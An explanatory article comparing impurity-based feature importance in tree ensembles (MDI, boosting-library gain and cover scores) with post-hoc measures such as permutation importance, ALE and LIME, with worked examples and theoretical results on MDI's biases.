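# Built-in feature importance in tree ensembles compared with post-hoc explanations of neural networks

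## What is the difference between intrinsic and post-hoc feature importance?

Feature importance scores describe how much each input variable matters to a predictive model. Analysts use them to check a model for mistakes, decide which variables are worth measuring, and look for relationships in data. Some models, such as ensembles of decision trees, produce intrinsic scores as a by-product of training. For models that don't, such as ordinary neural networks, an analyst has to estimate post-hoc scores by experimenting on the finished model.

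### The models

In supervised learning, an algorithm learns to predict an answer from examples whose answers are known. With tabular data, each example is a row. In a table of house sales, each row is one sale, the columns for floor area, age and distance from the city centre are features, and the price is the target. A loss function, such as the squared difference between the predicted and actual price, measures the error. Training searches for a function from features to target with a small loss, and analysts then check that function on rows they kept out of training.

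A decision tree predicts by splitting the rows into ever smaller groups. At each node, the training algorithm tries the available features and thresholds (for example, floor area below 90 square metres) and keeps the split that leaves the target values least mixed within the two resulting groups. This mixing is called impurity, and it is usually measured by variance for numerical targets and by entropy or the Gini index for classes. The Gini index is the chance of mislabelling a random row in a group by giving it a label drawn at random from that group. The algorithm stops splitting a group when it is pure or too small, and each final group, or leaf, predicts its average target value or most common class.

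Deep trees fit the noise in their training rows, so practitioners combine many of them. A random forest often contains several hundred trees, each grown independently on rows drawn at random with replacement. Each split uses only a random subset of the features, and the forest averages the trees' predictions or takes a vote. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. *Ensembles*, part of the documentation for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, recommends boosted trees for tabular data in particular.

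A feed-forward neural network passes a row through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function. Training adjusts all the weights together in small steps to lower the loss, so a drop in error isn't tied to one feature, as it is when a tree splits. The trained weights are also hard to interpret, since a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning.

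Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of neural network. They are pretrained, take the labelled rows as context, and predict without fitting any parameters to the task. According to *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026), they match or beat tuned boosted trees on many small and medium-sized tables. *OmniTabBench* (2026), a large benchmark, classes them separately from both boosted trees and conventionally trained networks because they learn so differently. An "ordinary" neural network here means a conventionally trained one.

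### Where the four main measures stand

Feature importance measures differ not only in when their scores are produced but also in their scope and the model access they require. A global measure describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, while a local measure describes a single prediction. A model-specific measure requires access to the internals of one type of model. A model-agnostic measure uses only inputs and outputs, so it works with any predictive model.

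Mean decrease in impurity (MDI) adds up the impurity reductions from all splits on a feature, weighted by the share of rows reaching each split, and averages over the trees. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the rows and measures how much the model's error rises. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots a feature's average effect on the prediction as a curve, built from small changes at realistic data points. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates artificial points around one row and collects the model's predictions for them. It then fits a linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to points closer to the row, and uses the coefficients as the explanation.

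| Measure | Raw material | Scope | Works on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | Splits made during training | Global | Tree models | One score per feature |
| Permutation importance | Errors of the finished model on shuffled data | Global | Any model | One score per feature |
| ALE | Changes in the finished model's predictions | Global | Any model | One curve per feature |
| LIME | The finished model's predictions near one row | Local | Any model | One signed coefficient per feature, for that row |

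An analyst can apply MDI, permutation importance, ALE and LIME to a forest, but can't apply MDI to a neural network. MDI and permutation importance are the most commonly used global measures for forests, according to *Interpretable Network-assisted Random Forest+* (2025). Neither ALE nor LIME yields a global ranking directly. *Methods Overview* separates methods that rank features from methods for feature effects, which show the relationship between input and output, and lists ALE among the latter. To compare ALE or LIME with MDI, an analyst first has to reduce each ALE curve to a number or pool LIME coefficients across many rows, and there is more than one way to do either.

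### A disputed label

Authors disagree about whether MDI is intrinsic. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a forest's ranking as "a by-product of training", which is the usual reason for calling it intrinsic. Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, also class variable importance as "ante hoc", a common synonym for intrinsic. But their category is loose. It also includes partial dependence plots, which are curves of average predictions, and the permutation score that Leo Breiman introduced with random forests. Both require querying the forest after training.

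*Methods Overview* classifies MDI, also called Gini importance, as a model-specific post-hoc method. The chapter reserves interpretability by design for models whose form keeps them readable, such as linear regressions and decision trees, and treats whatever an analyst extracts from a less readable model as post-hoc. *Argument-Aware Semantic Alignment of Normative Texts* (2026), an applied paper that uses a forest as its classifier, describes Gini importance as already implicit in the trained tree, but also calls the score that the analyst then extracts from the tree "post-hoc".

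Much of this dispute comes from using "intrinsic" to describe both models and scores. A small tree is readable because anyone can follow a house from the root to a leaf and see why the tree predicts a given price. The tree's importance score preserves almost none of that information. It contains no thresholds or direction, so floor area gets a positive number whether larger houses cost more or less, and the score doesn't show that floor area might matter only near the city centre. A forest of 500 deep trees still has importance scores, but it is too large to read in this way. Haddouchi and Berrado similarly explain that people call forests black boxes because the number and depth of the trees make the result nearly impossible to follow, even though the procedure for building a forest is easy to understand. MDI is therefore intrinsic in the sense that it is calculated from quantities produced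 during training, but this does not make a forest an interpretable model.

Calling a measure intrinsic can also imply that it is better. In *Explainable Multi-class Classification of the CAMH COVID-19 Mental Health Data*, Hu and Sokolova (2021) trained six types of classifier on 6,021 responses to a series of Canadian surveys, to predict which of six survey waves a response came from. They compared LIME with Gini importance on the two best models, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, each with an accuracy of about 68%. They argue that ante-hoc explanations are "more reliable" because they reflect a model's internal mechanism. This doesn't follow, because although impurity totals do reflect the splits, they come from the training rows, where a split on pure noise can lower impurity too. One has to test whether they are a good guide to the finished model.

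Statisticians have a further usage that differs from both of these. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define intrinsic importance as a feature's potential to predict the outcome in a population, regardless of the algorithm used. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call any importance tied to a fitted model "extrinsic" and give impurity importance and permutation importance as examples. MDI is therefore extrinsic in this usage, although the interpretability literature calls it intrinsic.

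### Three questions behind one word

A feature's importance can mean how much the training algorithm used it, how much the finished model relies on it, or how strongly it is related to the outcome in the world. These can differ for the same feature in the same data.

MDI bears most directly on what the training algorithm used, because it is a tally of the splits. Permutation importance bears on what the finished model relies on. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give that idea a formal definition, which they call model reliance:

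$$\text{MR} = \frac{\text{expected loss with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the feature intact}}$$

A model reliance of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. Fisher and colleagues distinguish model reliance from algorithm reliance, which an analyst measures by training one model with the feature and another without it, then comparing their losses. Because the second model can use other features to make up for the missing one, the comparison describes the training procedure rather than either model's reliance on the feature.

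The features a model relies on may differ from those that carry information in the world. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* warns that a feature of low importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one. Williamson and colleagues likewise object that model-based scores in general may make a highly predictive feature look unimportant only because it plays a small role in the given algorithm. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) distinguishes the "universal" predictive power of a set of features from the power that a particular model derives from it.

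"Related to the outcome" is itself ambiguous. Let $v(S)$ be the drop in the lowest achievable prediction error when one moves from guessing a constant to using the set of features $S$. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen define several population-level importances from this quantity. Two of them are

$$\text{marginal: } v(\{j\}) \qquad\qquad \text{conditional: } v(\text{all features}) - v(\text{all features except } j)$$

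Marginal importance measures how well feature $j$ predicts the outcome alone, and conditional importance measures what it adds once all the other features are known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples in which they differ. In the first, the features are two independent fair coins and the outcome is 1 when exactly one shows heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it, so a perfect model relies on both. Each coin therefore has zero marginal importance and high conditional importance. In the second, the outcome equals one feature, and another feature is a slightly noisy copy of it. The copy predicts the outcome well alone but adds nothing once the original is known. Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can capture both kinds of association.

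How far can a fitted model stand in for the world? Zhao and Williamson work this out for measures that compare prediction error with and without a feature. Under squared-error loss, the gap between the fitted importance and the population importance is exactly

$$\|\hat f_{-j} - f^*_{-j}\|^2 - \|\hat f - f^*\|^2$$

where $\hat f$ is the fitted model, $f^*$ is the best possible predictor, the subscript $-j$ marks the versions without the feature, and the double bars denote the size of the difference averaged over the population. If both fitted models approach their best possible versions, the gap vanishes. If they don't, a feature can look too important or not important enough, depending on which of the two models is further off. The result does not carry over to MDI, which makes no such comparison.

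Some applications call for understanding the model more than the world. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, and found that the better variant depended on the application. They contrasted credit risk modelling with biological discovery. The same seems true of importance scores in general. A bank that must account for its lending model needs to understand that model, including its quirks, while a biologist mostly wants to use a model to learn about biology.

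None of the three questions is about causation. A good forecasting model would use a barometer reading to help predict a storm, but moving the barometer's needle would not change the weather. Machine learning methods mostly aim at prediction and put little emphasis on causes, as Lommers, El Harzli and Kim (2021) observe of their use in economics in *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research*. Claiming that changing a feature would change the outcome requires an experiment or further assumptions about how the data arose.

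### Measuring whether two rankings agree

MDI is measured in units of impurity and LIME coefficients in units of the model's output, so researchers usually compare the feature rankings and ignore the sizes of the scores. Suppose two scores rank five features of the house-price table as follows.

| Feature | Rank by score A | Rank by score B | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1 | 2 | 1 |
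| Distance from centre | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Number of rooms | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Garden size | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation uses the whole ordering. With $n$ features, no ties, and $d$ for the difference between a feature's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6$$

Spearman's correlation runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's correlation instead counts pairs of features. Here the two scores order seven of the ten pairs the same way and three differently, which gives (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Because the two measures can give different values for the same rankings, a Spearman value from one paper is not comparable with a Kendall value from another.

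Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked features. For k = 3, these are floor area, distance and age under score A, and distance, floor area and rooms under score B. The Jaccard index divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one, which here gives 2/4 = 0.5. Some authors divide by k instead, which gives 2/3. The choice of k matters a good deal, since the same rankings have a Jaccard index of 0 at k = 1 and 1 at k = 2.

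With so few features, rankings often appear to agree by chance. Two random orderings of five features have an average top-3 Jaccard index of 0.46, so the 0.5 in the example is almost no evidence of real agreement. A Spearman correlation of 0.6 or more occurs in about one random pair in six. The same values would be much stronger evidence with fifty features.

Even a reliable figure for the agreement between two feature rankings does not show why they differ. Ewald and colleagues used a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features, then scored the features by permutation importance and by retraining without each one. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of data collection were in the top six under both measures, but in different orders. The data and the learning algorithm were the same, so the choice of measure accounts for the difference.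 Fisher and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which two models predict almost equally well but rely on quite different features. Applying one measure to both models would then give two different rankings, and both could be correct.

A forest's MDI scores and a neural network's LIME scores differ in both the model and the measure. If the rankings differ, the network may rely on different features than the forest does, LIME may rank features differently from MDI even on the same model, or both. To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to change either the model or the measure while keeping the other fixed.

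## How does a tree ensemble compute importance while it trains?

Mean decrease in impurity (MDI) takes almost no extra computation. A tree-growing algorithm already calculates how much each candidate split would lower impurity, so computing MDI only requires adding up the reductions from the chosen splits for each feature. Interpreting the total is much harder, and researchers have proved exact results about what it estimates only for idealised forests or idealised data.

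### How CART chooses a split

Most tree ensembles grow their trees with a version of CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone described in a 1984 book. It starts with all the training rows in one node, the root. For each numerical feature, it sorts the rows by value and tries a cut halfway between each pair of neighbouring values, so a node of $n$ rows with distinct values has $n-1$ candidate cuts. For a categorical feature with $c$ categories, it tries the ways of dividing the categories into two groups, of which there are at most $2^{c-1}-1$ (Li and Melikechi, *Just Add Noise*, 2026). CART uses the candidate that lowers impurity most to split the rows into two child nodes, then repeats the search in each.

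Suppose four houses with floor areas of 60, 75, 110 and 130 square metres sold for 200, 220, 380 and 400 thousand euros. The variance of the prices is 8,200. A cut at 92.5 square metres separates the two cheap houses from the two expensive ones and leaves a variance of 100 on each side, a drop of 8,100. Cuts at 67.5 and 120 square metres each lower the variance by about 3,333. CART therefore cuts at 92.5, unless a cut on another feature lowers the variance more.

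The search for splits is greedy. It takes the best split for the current node without checking which later splits that choice would make possible, and it never goes back. Scikit-learn's guide to decision trees warns that each choice is only locally optimal. Trees have particular trouble with rules in which two features matter only in combination.

A random forest deliberately limits the greedy search to $K$ randomly drawn features at each node, and the choice of $K$ strongly affects the importance scores. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, gives a third of the features as the default for regression. Every node gets the full CART search if $K$ equals the number of features, while chance alone decides which feature the node splits on if $K$ is 1.

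### From impurity to MDI

For a node in which a share $p_k$ of the rows belongs to class $k$, the usual impurity measures are as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Two classes, 50:50 | Two classes, 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Entropy (in bits) | $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ | 1 | 0.72 |
| Variance (classes coded 0 and 1) | mean squared distance from the node's average | 0.25 | 0.16 |

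The Gini index, entropy and variance are all zero in a pure node. For a target coded 0 and 1, variance is half the Gini index, so the two always favour the same splits and give the same importance scores once the scores are scaled to add up to one. Entropy has a slightly different shape and can favour different splits.

Write $i(t)$ for the impurity of node $t$, and $n_t$, $n_L$ and $n_R$ for the numbers of rows in the node and its two children. The impurity decrease of a split is

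$$\Delta i(t) = i(t) - \frac{n_L}{n_t}\, i(t_L) - \frac{n_R}{n_t}\, i(t_R)$$

With $n$ training rows and $T$ trees, the importance of feature $j$ is

$$\text{MDI}(j) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{\text{trees}} \;\; \sum_{t \text{ splits on } j} \frac{n_t}{n}\, \Delta i(t)$$

Each split is weighted by $n_t/n$ because a split near the root affects the predictions for more rows than a split near the leaves. *Oblique Random Forests*, part of the documentation for the Python tree library treeple, gives this reason and adds that averaging over several randomised trees lowers the variance of the importance estimate.

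Within one tree, the weighted impurity left after a split is the starting point for the splits below it, so the scores of all features add up to the root's impurity minus the weighted impurity left in the leaves. Libraries usually divide by this sum so that the scores add up to one, even for a forest trained on random numbers. A normalised MDI of 0.3 means that splits on the feature account for 30% of the impurity that the trees removed, which could be nearly all the impurity in the data or very little of it.

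### A worked example with ten rows

Take two binary features, A and B, and a target that is 1 exactly when they are equal.

| A | B | Target | Number of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Five of the ten rows have target 1, so the root's Gini index is 0.5.

A split on A puts five rows on each side. Where A is 1, four of the five targets are 1, and where A is 0, one is. Each side has a Gini index of 0.32, so the decrease is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. A split on B puts eight rows on one side, four of each class, and two rows on the other, one of each class. Both sides still have a Gini index of 0.5, so the decrease is 0. CART therefore splits on A.

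Only B can still separate the classes in the two child nodes. In each node, a split on B gives two pure leaves and lowers the Gini index from 0.32 to 0. Each node holds half of the rows, so the two splits add 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.32 to B's importance.

| Feature | Weighted Gini decrease | Normalised MDI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1 |

Feature B gets the higher score, even though it was useless at the root, where the algorithm chose A instead. B's contribution appeared only after the algorithm had split the rows on A.

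If the tree had split on B first, that split would have removed no impurity, and the splits on A below it would have removed all of it: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. A would then have a normalised MDI of 1 and B a score of 0. Both trees compute the same function and predict the target perfectly, but their MDI scores differ because MDI also depends on the order of the splits. Permutation importance uses only a model's outputs, so it would be the same for both trees.

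The ranking also depends on the forest's settings. In a large table with the same proportions, a forest with $K = 2$ compares both features at every root and nearly always starts with A, so B ranks first with a normalised score of about 0.64. With $K = 1$, half of the trees start with A and half with B. The average Gini decreases are then (0.18 + 0.5)/2 = 0.34 for A and (0.32 + 0)/2 = 0.16 for B, so A ranks first with 0.68, although the predictions are the same as with $K = 2$.

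### What boosting libraries report instead

Gradient boosting libraries offer several built-in importance scores with easily confused names. The basic quantity is the gain of a split, the amount by which the split lowers the training loss. With squared-error loss and no penalty on the leaf values, the gain is the drop in the sum of squared errors, which equals the decrease in variance multiplied by the number of rows in the node.

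XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists five types of importance for tree models. "Weight", the default for the `get_score` function, is the number of splits on a feature. "Gain" and "cover" are averages per split, and "total_gain" and "total_cover" are the corresponding sums. Cover roughly measures how many rows a feature's splits handle. Strictly, it sums the second derivatives of the loss over those rows, which equals the row count under squared error. `get_score` omits features that the trees never used, so an analyst who compares full rankings has to add them back with a score of zero.

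LightGBM, another widely used library, also counts splits by default. Its "gain" option returns the total gain, while XGBoost's returns the average. If a paper reports "gain importance" without naming the library and the function, readers can't tell which of the two it is.

CatBoost takes a different approach. According to CatBoost's *Feature importance*, the default score outside ranking tasks, PredictionValuesChange, is calculated from the finished leaves. For a given feature, it compares pairs of leaves that lie on opposite sides of a split on that feature. If the two leaves predict $v_1$ and $v_2$ and hold $c_1$ and $c_2$ rows, the pair contributes

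$$(v_1 - \bar v)^2 c_1 + (v_2 - \bar v)^2 c_2, \qquad \bar v = \frac{v_1 c_1 + v_2 c_2}{c_1 + c_2}$$

and the library scales the totals to add up to 100. CatBoost normally grows symmetric trees, in which all nodes at the same depth use the same split. The tree from the ten-row table happens to have this form, with A at the root and B in both nodes below it. The leaves for (1,1) and (0,1) differ only in A, predict 1 and 0, and hold four rows each, so this pair contributes 2. The leaves for (1,0) and (0,0) hold one row each and contribute 0.5, which gives A 2.5 in total. The two pairs that differ only in B contribute 0.8 each, or 1.6 in total.

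The following table applies all of these scores to that one tree, assuming squared-error loss and no penalties.

| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised MDI | 0.36 | 0.64 | B |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | B |
| Total gain | 0.9 | 1.6 | B |
| Average gain | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |
| Average cover | 10 | 5 | A |
| Total cover | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| PredictionValuesChange | 61 | 39 | A |

The measures disagree because they calculate different things, not because of noise or sampling, since there is only one tree and every number is exact. Total gain adds the gains from B's two splits, while average gain compares the mean gain of those splits with the gain from A's single split. Cover doesn't measure how useful a split was. PredictionValuesChange treats each feature as if the tree had split on it last, so it doesn't depend on which feature came first.

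Split counts and gains differ more as boosting continues. Suppose XGBoost fits the ten rows repeatedly with a learning rate of 0.3, so each tree corrects only 30% of the remaining error. With every tree, the residuals shrink to 0.7 times their previous size and the gains to 0.49 times. By the tenth tree, a split brings less than 0.2% of the gain it brought in the first, but it still adds one to the split count. Counting splits therefore favours features that the algorithm uses for many small late corrections. It also favours features that the algorithm can split in many places, which is one form of the wider bias towards features with many values.

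CatBoost's alternative, LossFunctionChange, compares the model's loss with and without a feature. Retraining without each feature would take a lot of computation, so CatBoost approximates the retrained model by removing the feature from the existing trees and averaging the leaves it separated. This requires a dataset and can give negative values, so LossFunctionChange is much closer to a post-hoc score than to MDI, even though it is built into the library.

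### What MDI estimates in totally randomised trees

MDI began as a heuristic. *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees* (Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2013) derives an exact formula for the value it converges to by analysing a forest much simpler than those used in practice.

Their result assumes that the target and all $p$ features are categorical, and that there are infinitely many training rows and trees. The trees are totally randomised, meaning that each node splits on a feature drawn at random from those not yet used on its branch, regardless of the target. Each split creates one branch for every value of the feature, and a branch ends only when it has used every feature.

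Their formula uses mutual information, written $I(X_j; Y)$, which is the average drop in the entropy of the target $Y$ on learning feature $X_j$. The conditional version $I(X_j; Y \mid S)$ is the further drop for someone who already knows the features in a set $S$. Slightly rearranged, the theorem is

$$\text{MDI}(j) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=0}^{p-1} \; \frac{1}{\binom{p-1}{k}} \sum_{|S| = k} I(X_j; Y \mid S)$$

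where $S$ runs over the sets of $k$ other features. The formula is an average of averages. In a totally randomised tree, a feature is equally likely to appear at any depth, and all sets of features that could lie above it at that depth are equally likely too. MDI thus measures what a feature adds, averaged over everything the tree might already know. These are also the weights of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) develops this connection.

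With two features, the formula reduces to half the information a feature gives alone plus half the information it adds once the other is known. Louppe and colleagues show that the formula also holds for other impurity measures, so one can check it on the ten-row table using the Gini index. A lowers the index by 0.18 alone and by 0.5 once B is known, so its importance is 0.34. B lowers it by 0 alone and by 0.32 once A is known, so its importance is 0.16. These values match those of the forest with $K = 1$. With entropy, A's normalised score would be 0.64 instead of 0.68. As *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) points out, the choice of impurity measure does not affect how totally randomised trees grow, but it still changes the scores.

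In such a forest, the scores of all features add up to the total information that they jointly carry about the target. A feature has zero importance if and only if it is irrelevant, meaning that it adds no information about the target to any set of other features. Adding irrelevant features to the table does not change the scores of the relevant ones.

Of these properties, only the sum carries over to ordinary random forests. Louppe and colleagues had already shown that the formula fails when $K$ is larger than 1, although *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (2016) restates it as though it held for any fully developed trees. In the earlier example, a feature $X_1$ determines the target and $X_2$ is a slightly noisy copy of it. Totally randomised trees give the two almost equal scores. With $K = 2$, every tree compares them at the root and picks $X_1$. The child nodes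 are then pure, so $X_2$ gets a score of zero despite being nearly as informative. Louppe and colleagues call this masking. If a column of pure noise is added and $K$ stays at 2, some roots will draw $X_2$ and the noise but not $X_1$, and $X_2$ regains a positive score. The importance of a useful feature therefore depends on how many irrelevant features are in the table.

Louppe and colleagues tested the effect of masking on a small problem in which the target is a digit from 0 to 9 and the features are the seven segments of a calculator display, each on or off. For $K = 1$, the scores from a forest of 10,000 trees closely matched the formula. For $K = 7$, only the upper-left and lower-left segments ever appeared at the root. The upper-left segment's score rose from 0.58 to 0.80 bits, and the lower-right segment's score fell from 0.22 to 0.12. The ranking changed much less. Two neighbouring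 pairs swapped places, giving a Spearman correlation of 0.93 between the two orderings.

Not everyone should switch to totally randomised trees. With limited data, no forest can estimate what a feature adds to every possible set of other features, and Louppe and colleagues accept that it is sensible to concentrate on the promising splits, even if the resulting scores are biased.

### What MDI estimates for independent, additive features

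Scornet analysed CART itself with numerical features and a numerical target. For any regression tree, the telescoping sum gives an exact identity:

$$\text{variance of the target} = \sum_j \text{MDI}(j) + \text{mean squared training error}$$

Dividing the sum of a tree's unnormalised scores by the variance of the target gives the share of variance that the tree explains in its training rows, or the training $R^2$. If a tree keeps splitting until each leaf holds one row, its training error is zero, so the scores add up to the whole variance of the target, including the part that is noise. If noise makes up half of the variance, half of the total importance comes from fitting noise. Scornet therefore warns against ever using MDI from fully grown trees, though random forests commonly use such trees.

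For trees of limited depth, Scornet proves that individual scores also have a clear target, provided the data follow an additive model:

$$Y = m_1(X_1) + m_2(X_2) + \dots + m_d(X_d) + \varepsilon$$

As the number of rows grows, the MDI of feature $j$ in a sufficiently deep but still truncated tree approaches the variance of $m_j(X_j)$, the part of the target's variance that comes from that feature. This result requires that the features be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that each function $m_j$ be continuous, and that the noise $\varepsilon$ be Gaussian and independent of the features. For example, if $Y = 3X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, the scores approach 9/12 and 1/12, or 0.9 and 0.1 after normalisation.

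In an additive model with independent features, the order of the splits does not matter, because a split on one feature leaves the variance due to the others unchanged. Every tree therefore approaches the same scores, and a forest only makes the estimates less noisy. Scornet also notes that permutation importance estimates the same quantity, apart from a factor of two. If the two measures rank features differently on such data, the cause must be estimation error, for example from too few rows or trees that are too deep.

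The results of Louppe and colleagues and of Scornet cover very different situations.

| Assumption | Louppe and colleagues | Scornet's additive result |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Categorical, may depend on each other | Continuous, independent, uniform |
| Relationship to the target | Any, including interactions | Sum of separate effects plus Gaussian noise |
| Choice of splits | Random | CART |
| Branches per split | One per value | Two |
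| Depth | Until every feature is used | Limited |
| Number of rows | Infinite | Tending to infinity |

A random forest trained on house sales, with numerical and categorical columns, correlated features and deep trees, meets neither set of conditions. Li and Melikechi similarly object that most theory on tree-based importance assumes all features are continuous, while the work of Louppe and colleagues covers neither continuous features nor CART. Scornet's additive result also gives no rate of convergence, so even where its additive assumptions hold, an analyst cannot use it to judge how far to trust a ranking from 500 rows. Scornet does point to partial results by other researchers, including a rate for the scores of irrelevant features.

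### Interactions and dependence

The ten-row table shows why importance has no clear target when features interact. A and B are independent in it, since B is 1 in four rows out of five whether A is 1 or 0. Of the target's variance of 0.25, A alone accounts for 0.09 and B alone for 0. The remaining 0.16 exists only because the effect of each feature depends on the other. If a tree splits on A first, this whole interaction counts toward B's importance, and if it splits on B first, the interaction counts toward A's. With $K = 1$, the forest divides it evenly between the two, but the data do not determine which division is correct.

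Scornet proves the same point for a smoother case, in which the target is $2^d\alpha$ times the product of the $d$ features, plus noise, where $\alpha$ is a constant. The sum of the scores still converges to the explained variance. But even with unlimited data, two valid CART trees can give one feature scores that differ by $\alpha^2/16$, depending on which feature they split first. With two features, this difference is about 8% of the total importance. As in the ten-row table, the feature that is split second gets more importance, so the feature at the top of a tree is not necessarily the most important.

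Dependence between features can distort importance scores more. Scornet considers $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \alpha X_3 + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are positively correlated and $X_3$ is independent of both. The tree splits first on $X_3$ only if its coefficient is more than twice theirs, because a cut on $X_1$ also separates high values of $X_2$ from low ones. The combined score of $X_1$ and $X_2$ converges to the variance of their sum, which exceeds the sum of their separate variances. If their effects had opposite signs, the correlation would lower the combined score instead.

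In a single tree, the split of this combined score between the two features is almost arbitrary. At a correlation of 0.75, a tree that cuts on $X_1$ first gives $X_1$ about 93% of the pair's importance, and a tree that cuts on $X_2$ first gives $X_1$ about 7%, although the two features play identical roles in the equation. Scornet recommends averaging over many shallow trees in the hope that random feature selection will even out the shares. An even split is a natural answer when the two features are interchangeable, but in general averaging makes the scores stable without determining what they should be. In the ten-row table, adding trees would bring A's score closer to 0.68 if $K$ is 1, and to 0.36 if $K$ is 2.

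## When do impurity scores mislead, and can they be repaired?

MDI can rank a column of random numbers above features that matter. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, added such a column to US census data and trained a random forest on 5,000 rows to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. MDI ranked the random column third of 14 features. This happens because MDI favours features with many possible splits and scores each split on the same rows that the algorithm used to choose it. MDI also divides importance among correlated features, which can push a useful feature far down the ranking.

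### Features with many possible splits

In a node of 120 rows, CART has one candidate split on a binary feature, 119 on a continuous feature and up to 524,287 on an unordered feature with 20 categories. Even if none of these features is related to the target, some splits will look useful by chance, and the best of 119 splits will usually look better than a single split. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) compare this to multiple testing, where a researcher who runs enough tests will find something significant by luck.

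They demonstrated the bias on simulated datasets of 120 rows, with one continuous feature and four categorical ones with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first simulation, the target was a coin flip unrelated to any feature, so a fair measure would score all five equally. Over 1,000 runs, Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories. In the second simulation, only the two-category feature affected the target, with a 30% probability of a positive outcome for one category and 70% for the other. Gini importance still failed to pick it out, giving it an average score only slightly higher than in the first simulation.

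The bias also affected predictions. In the second simulation, the standard forest misclassified 40% of new rows, while a forest with unbiased split selection misclassified 34%. The lowest possible error rate was 30%. So the irrelevant features' high scores were partly accurate as a description of the forest, which did split on them, but misleading about the data.

Li and Melikechi prove that more data can make this preference stronger. If no feature is related to the target, the probability that CART splits the root on a continuous feature instead of a categorical one approaches 1 as the number of rows grows. This happens because a categorical feature has a fixed number of possible splits, so its best impurity decrease multiplied by the number of rows stays bounded. A continuous feature gains possible splits as rows are added, and the same product grows without limit. If the trees have limited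 depth and every split node holds at least a fixed share of the rows, the continuous features eventually receive all of the normalised importance.

The growth is extremely slow, though, because it follows the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rows, which is about 1.9 for a thousand rows and 2.6 for a million. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias but not its size in a real table.

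### Scoring splits on the training rows

A split cannot increase impurity on the rows used to make it, because each child node gets its own average. Splits on an irrelevant feature can therefore raise that feature's score by chance but never lower it. Zhou and Hooker compare this to judging a model by its training error.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, rewrote MDI in a form that makes the problem visible. For a given tree, let $f_j(x)$ be the total change in the node average as row $x$ passes through the splits on feature $j$. If a split on floor area sends a house from a node with an average price of 300 to a child with an average of 350, it adds 50 to floor area's contribution for that house. With variance as the impurity measure and $n$ rows in the tree's training sample,

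$$\text{MDI}(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_j(x_i)\, y_i$$

The contributions average zero over the training rows, so this is the covariance between a feature's contribution and the target. But the algorithm built $f_j$ from the same target values, so any noise the tree fitted counts as association. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point by showing that, in a single tree, a feature's MDI divided by the target's variance is exactly the training $R^2$ of a regression model that keeps only the splits on that feature.

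Deep trees fit more noise, so they give more credit to irrelevant features. Li and colleagues prove that the expected total MDI of all irrelevant features is at most

$$C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}$$

where $d$ is the maximum depth, $p$ the number of features, $m$ the minimum number of rows per leaf and $C$ a constant. The proof assumes that the irrelevant features are independent of each other and of the relevant ones. The bound suggests that larger leaves help a lot, while extra features do limited harm because $p$ enters only through its logarithm. Li and colleagues expect the noise credit to be very small if leaves hold more than about $\sqrt{n}$ rows.

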